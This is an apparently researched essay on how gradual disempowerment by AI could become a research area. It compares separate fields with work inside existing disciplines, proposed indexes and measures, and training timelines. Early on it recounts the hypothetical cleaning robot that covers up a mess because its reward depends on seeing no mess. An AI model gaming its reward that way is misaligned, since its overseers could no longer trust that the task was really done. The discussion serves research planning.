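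*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was a turning point. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote it. Several of them worked at Google or OpenAI, and all could write for machine learning researchers as colleagues. The paper used a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid breaking vases, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it if its reward depended on seeing no mess. It might also try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning, behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in, or need more supervision than people had time to give.

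"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments on each problem that researchers could try with existing systems. It acknowledged worries about far more capable AI, but argued that researchers could usefully discuss accidents without relying on such extreme scenarios. A student who dismissed the idea of superintelligence could therefore work on the agenda and publish the results. The paper came out as a preprint, so it gained its influence through its readers, without conference peer review.

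A year later, Christiano and others reported at NeurIPS that they had trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. AI companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots, which gave them a commercial reason to hire people who understood it.

AI safety research now appears at the main machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, as well as in preprints, company reports and posts on the Alignment Forum. In Roytburg and Miller's data, papers on safety or ethics made up about 6 per cent of the total, so the share for safety alone is smaller. That is still large for a subject that had hardly any conference papers when the Singularity Institute began.

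One of its early institutions, FHI, closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had made it stop hiring and fundraising. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* reports that the faculty has not made its reasons public. By then companies, other universities and non-profits employed people to work on alignment, one of the ideas FHI had helped to develop. No comparable group of employers would continue work on gradual disempowerment if the post-AGI workshops ended.

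This history suggests starting outside a discipline and then restating the question in terms its members can use. Restating it can leave out part of the original question. For example, the study of conversations with Claude made "disempowerment" measurable but omitted the state's need for its citizens.

AI safety is a poor guide for the study of gradual disempowerment, mainly because AI safety researchers could test their ideas on the same models that companies wanted to sell. An alignment researcher may know within weeks whether a training method works.

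### Global priorities research at Oxford

The closest thing to a deliberate test of embedding a research area in existing disciplines is the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which philosophers, economists and psychologists ran at Oxford from 2018 to 2025. It studied questions that matter to people trying to do as much good as possible, such as how much weight to give to future generations. It also aimed to get other academics to work on these questions, which many had neglected. Its funders included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

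GPI ran 20 academic workshops, a summer fellowship and two public lecture series, one in philosophy and one in economics. It also trained young economists before their doctorates, and lists 14 placements for them at universities including MIT, Stanford and Chicago. Its staff published in leading philosophy journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Some of these articles, such as David Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" (*Ethics*, 2024), criticised ideas popular among the institute's supporters. One staff article had human disempowerment in its title, but it was about AI takeover.

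Economics was harder for GPI. Its closing account lists 43 economics papers, 23 of which were published or forthcoming in journals. GPI staff wrote or co-wrote seven of the 23, and affiliates with posts elsewhere wrote another 13. Four articles were in the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica* or the *Journal of Political Economy*, which are among the most prestigious journals in economics, but none of the four had an author on GPI's staff.

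This was partly intentional. GPI kept only a small group of economists and expected researchers elsewhere to do most of the work, with its help. Anyone claiming that GPI changed economics would need to know whether its affiliates found their questions through the institute or would have written the same papers without it.

GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Its account does not give a reason, and no other published explanation seems to exist. When FHI shut 15 months earlier, a commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* thought GPI was probably the closest thing to it still at Oxford. FHI had been under a hiring freeze for years before it closed. Without knowing why GPI closed, we can't conclude from the two cases that universities reject such institutes. They do show that an institute inside a famous university can lack the permanence of a department.

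The institute's publications will outlast it, and the young economists it trained may return to its questions once they have secure jobs. Seven years is too short to tell whether they will, since someone who began a doctorate in 2020 might not have tenure until the 2030s.

Global priorities research was also unusually easy to fit into philosophy. A philosopher working alone, without data, can write a good paper about future generations, and referees can judge the argument from the paper itself. Most claims about gradual disempowerment, however, are predictions about economies and governments. Philosophers could help clarify what "influence" means, but a philosophy journal's referees could not say whether people will lose it.

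### The attempts that left no history

All of these areas succeeded at least well enough for someone to write about them, and the writer was often a participant. Røpke admits that writing the history of a field one belongs to is extraordinarily difficult, and GPI wrote its own history. Russell Sage describes its programme as "instrumental" in the growth of behavioural economics, which is probably true, though a foundation would want to believe this about its own programme.

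Accounts of successful fields can leave out earlier failures. A history of behavioural economics that starts with Kahneman and Tversky, for example, makes it look easier to get psychology into economics than it was. Herbert Simon had argued since the 1950s that economists should study how people really make decisions. Although he won the Nobel prize in 1978, his version of behavioural economics remained marginal within the discipline.

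Memetics is a failed field that left a published record. Its supporters wanted to study pieces of culture as things that copy themselves, roughly as genes do, and they had their own online journal from 1997 to 2005. In 2005, Bruce Edmonds, who had helped run the journal, wrote that the approach had failed to produce substantive results. Meanwhile, anthropologists and psychologists built mathematical models of cultural evolution and published them in established journals. The cultural part of the gradual disempowerment argument draws on their work. Memetics might also have failed inside an existing discipline if its basic idea was not good enough.

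Missing records could also make one option look better than the other. Suppose researchers try 40 times to found a field and 40 times to get an existing discipline to take up their question, and 10 attempts of each kind succeed. Historians write about 9 of the 10 successful fields and 6 of the 30 failed ones, because even a failed field leaves a few issues of a journal. Inside disciplines, they write about only 5 of the 10 successes, since the others have blended into ordinary research, and only 1 of the 30 failures, since an economist whose papers are rejected usually moves on to another topic. Among the recorded attempts, 60% of new fields and 83% of efforts inside disciplines would have succeeded, although the true rate is 25% for both.

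The five areas discussed here were chosen because their histories exist, so they cannot provide a success rate for either option. Suppose that new fields and attempts inside a discipline both succeed 25 per cent of the time, but that the existing histories cover 15 fields, of which 9 succeeded (60 per cent), and 6 attempts inside a discipline, of which 5 succeeded (83 per cent). Someone who read all these histories would wrongly conclude that working inside a discipline succeeds more often. With different hypothetical numbers, a separate field could look better instead.

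A fairer comparison would start with a list of attempts compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua could compare successful and unsuccessful research proposals because the Australian Research Council had kept both. Foundations such as Sloan and Russell Sage must also have turned down people who wanted to start new areas or reform old ones. Their archives might show what became of those people's ideas, but nobody seems to have looked.

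## Mixed arrangements and the time each option needs

Environmental economists founded their own journal and association and remained economists, so researchers do not have to choose between a fully separate field and no organisation. Four arrangements lie in between: a workshop whose members publish in their own disciplines, university posts shared by two departments, grant calls that address one discipline at a time, and a common measurement. Duvenaud and his colleagues have started a series of workshops, and some of them are working on a measurement. Nobody seems to have proposed in print joint posts or single-discipline grants for gradual disempowerment, so this report's account of those two is a reconstruction.

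### Workshops, joint posts and grants

The post-AGI workshops already come close to the first arrangement. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* invites people from machine learning, economics, political science and sociology, who can attend without leaving their disciplines. An economist can present a model of falling wages, hear from a political scientist that it takes property rights for granted, revise it and send it to an economics journal. Other economists still referee the result, which reduces the risk of isolation.

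A workshop does little for careers, because the economist's department will reward her article and ignore the conversation. Nobody at the workshop is responsible for combining her model with anyone else's study. After the Vancouver meeting, Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that no one had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests survive AGI. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin suggested to him that researchers should argue over how strong each effect is, drop the weak ones and map perhaps half a dozen scenarios. If every meeting revised the same scenarios, speakers would have something to come back and defend, but a funder would have to pay someone to maintain the scenarios between meetings.

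A joint post gives one researcher a job in two departments. When MIT announced its Schwarzman College of Computing in 2018, it planned 50 new posts, half of them shared with other departments at the university. No university seems to have advertised a joint post on gradual disempowerment. If political science and computer science departments created one, its holder would have a secure job, students from both fields and a good reason to study how the two fields connect.

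The main difficulty with joint posts is promotion. Someone with three good articles in each discipline might look half as productive as her colleagues to both departments. The departments could agree in writing that political science will make the decision and count the computer science papers, but she would then have a reason to favour political science journals. Each joint post also funds only one person, and several posts at different universities would not provide many referees.

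Grants can reach more people. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, divides much of its research agenda into disciplines such as economic and game theory, cognitive science and computational complexity, so an economist can easily find problems that suit her methods. The project funds research on aligning and controlling AI systems, but a foundation could use the same format for gradual disempowerment. It could ask economists how companies that profit from automation spend money on lobbying, and political scientists how governments treat citizens whose taxes they do not need.

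This format avoids jargon and should avoid some of the penalty on interdisciplinary proposals, since economists would be reviewing other economists. Foundations helped behavioural economists enter economics in a similar way. However, teams that each estimated one link might choose different countries and decades, so the funder would have to require some overlap and reserve money for someone to combine their work.

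### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

A common measurement would make such studies easier to combine. The Gradual Disempowerment Index that Turan and others are developing would turn vague claims, such as that people will be unable to advocate for their own interests, into questions with answers that anyone can check. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this is very hard, because question writers have to define what it means for a group to want something and then consider what would have happened if it had wanted something else. If citizens want lower rents and rents fall, they have influence only if rents would have stayed higher had they wanted something different.

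The index does not seem to have launched. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, covering how quickly society is adopting AI, readiness for AGI in 2030 and threats to democracy in the United States. Turan was listed to speak at the San Diego workshop on how a slow loss of control would work, but no list of questions for his index appears to be public. A separate website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society. This is not quite the same as tracking disempowerment, because AI and people can gain influence together, as when a small charity uses AI to challenge a planning decision it could not have afforded to fight before.

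The existing indexes suggest how the new one might work. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) explains that Metaculus answers a question too vague to forecast directly with a score from −100 to 100, based on forecasts on narrower questions. The simplest method is to convert each probability into a score, so that 0 per cent becomes −100, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 100 per cent becomes 100, and then average the scores. The questions and forecasts in this example are invented.

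| Question about 2035 | Forecast now | Score | Forecast a year later | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will labour receive more than half of US national income? | 80% | 60 | 95% | 90 |
| Will taxes on wages provide most US federal revenue? | 70% | 40 | 85% | 70 |
| Will people write most of the 100 best-selling novels? | 40% | −20 | 10% | −80 |
| Average | | 27 | | 27 |

The average stays at 27 even though forecasters have very little hope for human novelists. Researchers studying cross-system reinforcement would need the separate scores, preferably over many years, to see whether a fall in one tends to come before a fall in another.

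Metaculus already has something like a Gradual Disempowerment Index for the economy. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that forecasters expect US employment to fall by about 3 per cent by 2035, whereas the government projects growth of about 3 per cent. They expect the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2 per cent and the least exposed to grow by 4.6 per cent. But the hub covers only the labour market, so a full index would also have to cover the state and culture.

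The democracy index is the closest model for the political part. According to Metaculus, Bright Line Watch, a nonpartisan group that monitors American democracy, developed the index with questions based on the democratic principles it already used, and forecasters supply the probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* points out that such an index can rise before anything terrible has happened. If the chance that a government will cancel an election rises from 10 to 50 per cent, a forecast changes, but a measure that records only actual cancellations does not. Early warning would be even more valuable for gradual disempowerment if people could not regain their influence once they had lost it.

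Another concern in the blog is that partisans could join the site and enter extreme forecasts. Metaculus uses a median, which is harder to move than an average, but the democracy index is safe mainly because few people care enough to attack it. If governments began to regulate AI companies according to a disempowerment index, the companies would have a strong motive to manipulate it.

### Using one measure without agreeing on its meaning

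Political scientists and forecasters can both use the democracy index without agreeing on what democracy is. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" for such things in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), a study of a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum's director wanted evidence about evolution, its patron wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing nature, and the trappers who supplied the animals wanted to be paid, but they could all work with the same specimens. They also shared an outline map of California, on which amateur collectors marked trails and campsites while biologists drew ecological zones.

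A boundary object has to be flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. The museum's specimens were stable partly because the director taught collectors to record where and when they caught each animal. A trapper could do that without a theory of evolution, and the biologist did not need to know what the trapper had been paid.

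Labour's share of national income could serve the same purpose. An economist would use it to study the value of human work, and a political scientist to study how far the government depends on workers. An alignment researcher might treat it as a rough sign of how much work companies have handed to AI. They could disagree about whether a fall was dangerous and still use the same official figure. The word "disempowerment" alone does not give them shared data. Researchers can apply it to both conversations with Claude and oil revenue, but studies of those two subjects record none of the same facts.

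An index could therefore reduce both jargon and the neglect of links between systems without requiring anyone to change discipline, but it would not settle what its numbers mean. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed measures cannot distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If AI writes everyone's code, programmers may have lost control of their work, or they may just be getting more done. The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in each sector to find out which it is. It also questions whether having more options always means having more power, since someone who has a remote control for the universe but doesn't know what the buttons do is not particularly empowered.

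Trends can also be hard to explain. Sharma and colleagues found an increase in potentially disempowering conversations in user feedback, which was clearest after May 2025. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the mix of users sending feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, agree that no widely accepted measures exist and propose some that depend less on interpretation. Their measures concern decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

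If the committee of nine people decides by majority, any five can settle a matter, which gives 126 minimal coalitions, all made up of people. If ten AI systems join, a majority is ten out of 19, and there are 92,378 minimal coalitions. None is entirely human, but one consists only of AI systems. The average minimal coalition still has about 4.7 people among its ten members, so a report that gave only the average would make the committee look evenly balanced, even though people could no longer decide anything by themselves.

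Researchers could count coalitions on a company board, in a ministry or in a military command, so these measures are better candidates for a common scale than income shares or the complexity of legislation. They would be much harder to apply to culture, because customs spread without a formal vote. Nobody is obliged to act on a measure either, as Margaret Mitchell told CBS News. She argued that companies should also build deliberate pauses into automated work so that people stay involved.

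### How long each step takes

The slowest step is training people. Wendy Stock and John Siegfried found in *Time-to-Degree for the Economics Ph.D. Class of 2001–2002* (2006) that American economists in that class took a median of about five and a half years to finish their doctorates. British doctorates usually take three or four years, often after a master's degree.

Economics journals are also slow. Glenn Ellison reported in *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (2002) that leading journals typically accepted papers within six to nine months of submission around 1970, but that reviews and revisions had come to take about two years. Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon studied journals of all ranks in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (2013). They found that the average time from submission to publication was 18 months in business and economics, twice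 as long as in chemistry. Aboozar Hadavand, Daniel Hamermesh and Wesley Wilson found in *Publishing Economics* (2024) that economics was still slower than other social sciences, and attributed much of the delay to authors' slow revisions.

Machine learning conferences run on fixed schedules. Authors submitted papers to ICML 2025 at the end of January, received decisions in May and presented their work in July. Kulveit and colleagues' paper followed this timetable and appeared in the proceedings about six months after its release. An economist who submitted a paper to a leading journal on the same day might still have been revising it at the end of 2026.

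Workshops are even quicker. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* appeared 36 days before the San Diego meeting. The three meetings in the series were about five months apart (142 and 171 days). The short notice was probably easier for machine learning researchers already going to NeurIPS than for historians with classes to teach in December. Quick review also lets more mistakes through, such as the budget figures in Sahoo's workshop paper.

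### A calendar from January 2027

Suppose three projects start in January 2027. One group organises a workshop in March and another every five months after that. An economist spends a year on a paper, which a leading journal accepts two years after she submits it. A university takes until September 2028 to approve a doctoral programme, find supervisors and admit students, who each need five and a half years to finish. The approval time is a guess and may be optimistic.

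| Date | Workshop | Economics paper | Doctoral programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Organisers send invitations | Research begins | Planning begins |
| March 2027 | First meeting | Research continues | Planning continues |
| January 2028 | Third meeting | Economist submits the paper and posts a draft | Applicants apply |
| September 2028 | Four meetings held | Under review | First students arrive |
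| January 2030 | Seven meetings held | Journal accepts the paper | Students are in their second year |
| March 2034 | 17 meetings held | Other economists have had six years to respond to the draft | First students graduate |

If the first journal rejects the paper after six months and the next one takes the usual two years, acceptance slips to the middle of 2030. But anyone can read the draft starting in January 2028, so the delay matters more to the economist's career than to a government that wants her findings, unless the government will act only on peer-reviewed work.

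Someone who earned one of the new doctorates in 2034 and went straight into a teaching post at an American university might not get tenure until about 2040. A university could save years by letting students already in an economics or political science programme specialise in gradual disempowerment. Those in their second year in January 2027 could finish by about 2031, with degrees in subjects that employers know.

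### Two forecasts of different events

Whether 2034 is too late depends partly on how quickly AI advances. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes about preparing for AGI, forecasts when companies will have an automated coder, an AI that can do all of an AGI project's coding in place of its programmers. The group's April 2026 update gives two median dates, mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its panel of experts when AGI would arrive, and the median answer was 2050. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80 per cent. Together these answers imply a roughly 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, although panel medians do not combine exactly.

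An automated coder would not be AGI in this sense, since it might be a poor negotiator or teacher. Both forecasts could therefore be right. They would conflict only if an automated coder quickly led to AI that could do everything else. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think this is likely, and most of the institute's experts presumably do not.

By mid-2028, the earlier date for an automated coder, the workshop would have met four times and the economist's draft would have been public for about six months, but the doctoral students would not yet have arrived. By mid-2030, the journal would have accepted the paper and the students would be near the end of their second year. If AGI arrives in 2050, the first graduates would have had 16 years to work on the problem and could have trained students of their own.

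Neither forecast gives a date for gradual disempowerment. People could lose influence before AGI exists, since a government might depend on a few AI companies while many people still have jobs. Or they could keep much of their influence for years after AGI, through laws and property that take time to erode. The best time for research is before governments make decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as letting AI replace most soldiers, and nobody has forecast when they will make them.

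### Whether AI would shorten the calendar

AI can speed up some kinds of research more than others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. Hiring a team of top forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The Gradual Disempowerment Index could therefore be much cheaper to run than it would have been when Duvenaud described it. However, it would be odd for a measure of human influence to rely mainly on AI judgement.

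Research on gradual disempowerment needs conditional forecasts more than ordinary ones. A useful question would be how much less a government would spend on its citizens if AI companies came to pay most of its taxes. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it, though experts told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement. Even an accurate conditional forecast might not reveal a cause, a problem political scientists already have with oil states.

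Such forecasts are hard to test on past events because, as Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, the questions people write tend to be prompted by things that happened. If a visitor from the future asked him whether he was worried about Lithuania invading Canada, he would start to worry. An AI tuned on such questions would learn to expect too many dramatic events, a serious fault in a system meant to predict the loss of human influence. His group tries to avoid this by having the model predict whole newspaper headlines, but the scores then depend heavily on style, such as whether the model guessed a president's new nickname.

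Suppose AI halves both the year the economist spends on research and the year she spends on revisions during the paper's two years at the journal. The total falls from 36 months to 24, and the journal accepts her paper in January 2029. Editors and referees take 12 of those 24 months, and they might take longer if AI also helped everyone else submit more papers. AI could help referees too, but the journal would have to trust its judgement on the unfamiliar work that human referees find hard to assess.

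Some delays don't depend on how fast people work. A political scientist may have to wait for several elections to see whether citizens lose influence after their government changes its sources of revenue. AI would help doctoral students learn faster, but a university would still have to admit them, and employers might still expect them to have done several years of their own research. If AI did most of the analysis, people who could judge whether its assumptions about politics were sensible would be more valuable, and they take the longest to train.

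### When each option makes sense

Short timelines favour studying gradual disempowerment within existing disciplines, because economists and political scientists are already trained and could begin in January 2027. This approach also fits better if the links between societal systems are weak. It depends on journals agreeing to publish the work, or at least on governments agreeing to read drafts.

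A separate field needs more time and money. It makes sense if the links are strong, AGI is probably decades away, and a funder will commit for at least ten years, long enough for the first doctoral students to graduate and find jobs. It would be easier to justify if someone worked out a theory like the one Douglas hopes for and no existing discipline had referees who could follow it.

Workshops are worth holding under almost any forecast, if social scientists attend and return. Grants to single disciplines are better if a funder can choose questions that fit together and pay someone to combine the answers. A joint post works only if both departments agree at the start on how they will judge the person they hire. The index needs questions that people with different theories will all accept. It also needs someone to keep asking them in the same form for many years, because new wording could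 change the answers even when conditions have stayed the same.

A university unsure which forecast to believe could create a joint post in 2027 and put off the doctoral programme until researchers have estimated some of the links. Every year it waited would delay the first graduates by a year. The delay would matter most if AGI arrived in the late 2030s, just as the graduates were becoming experienced enough to help. It would matter little if an automated coder arrived in 2028 and AGI soon followed, because the graduates would have been too late anyway. It would also matter little if AGI arrived in 2050, because they would still have had more than a decade beforehand.
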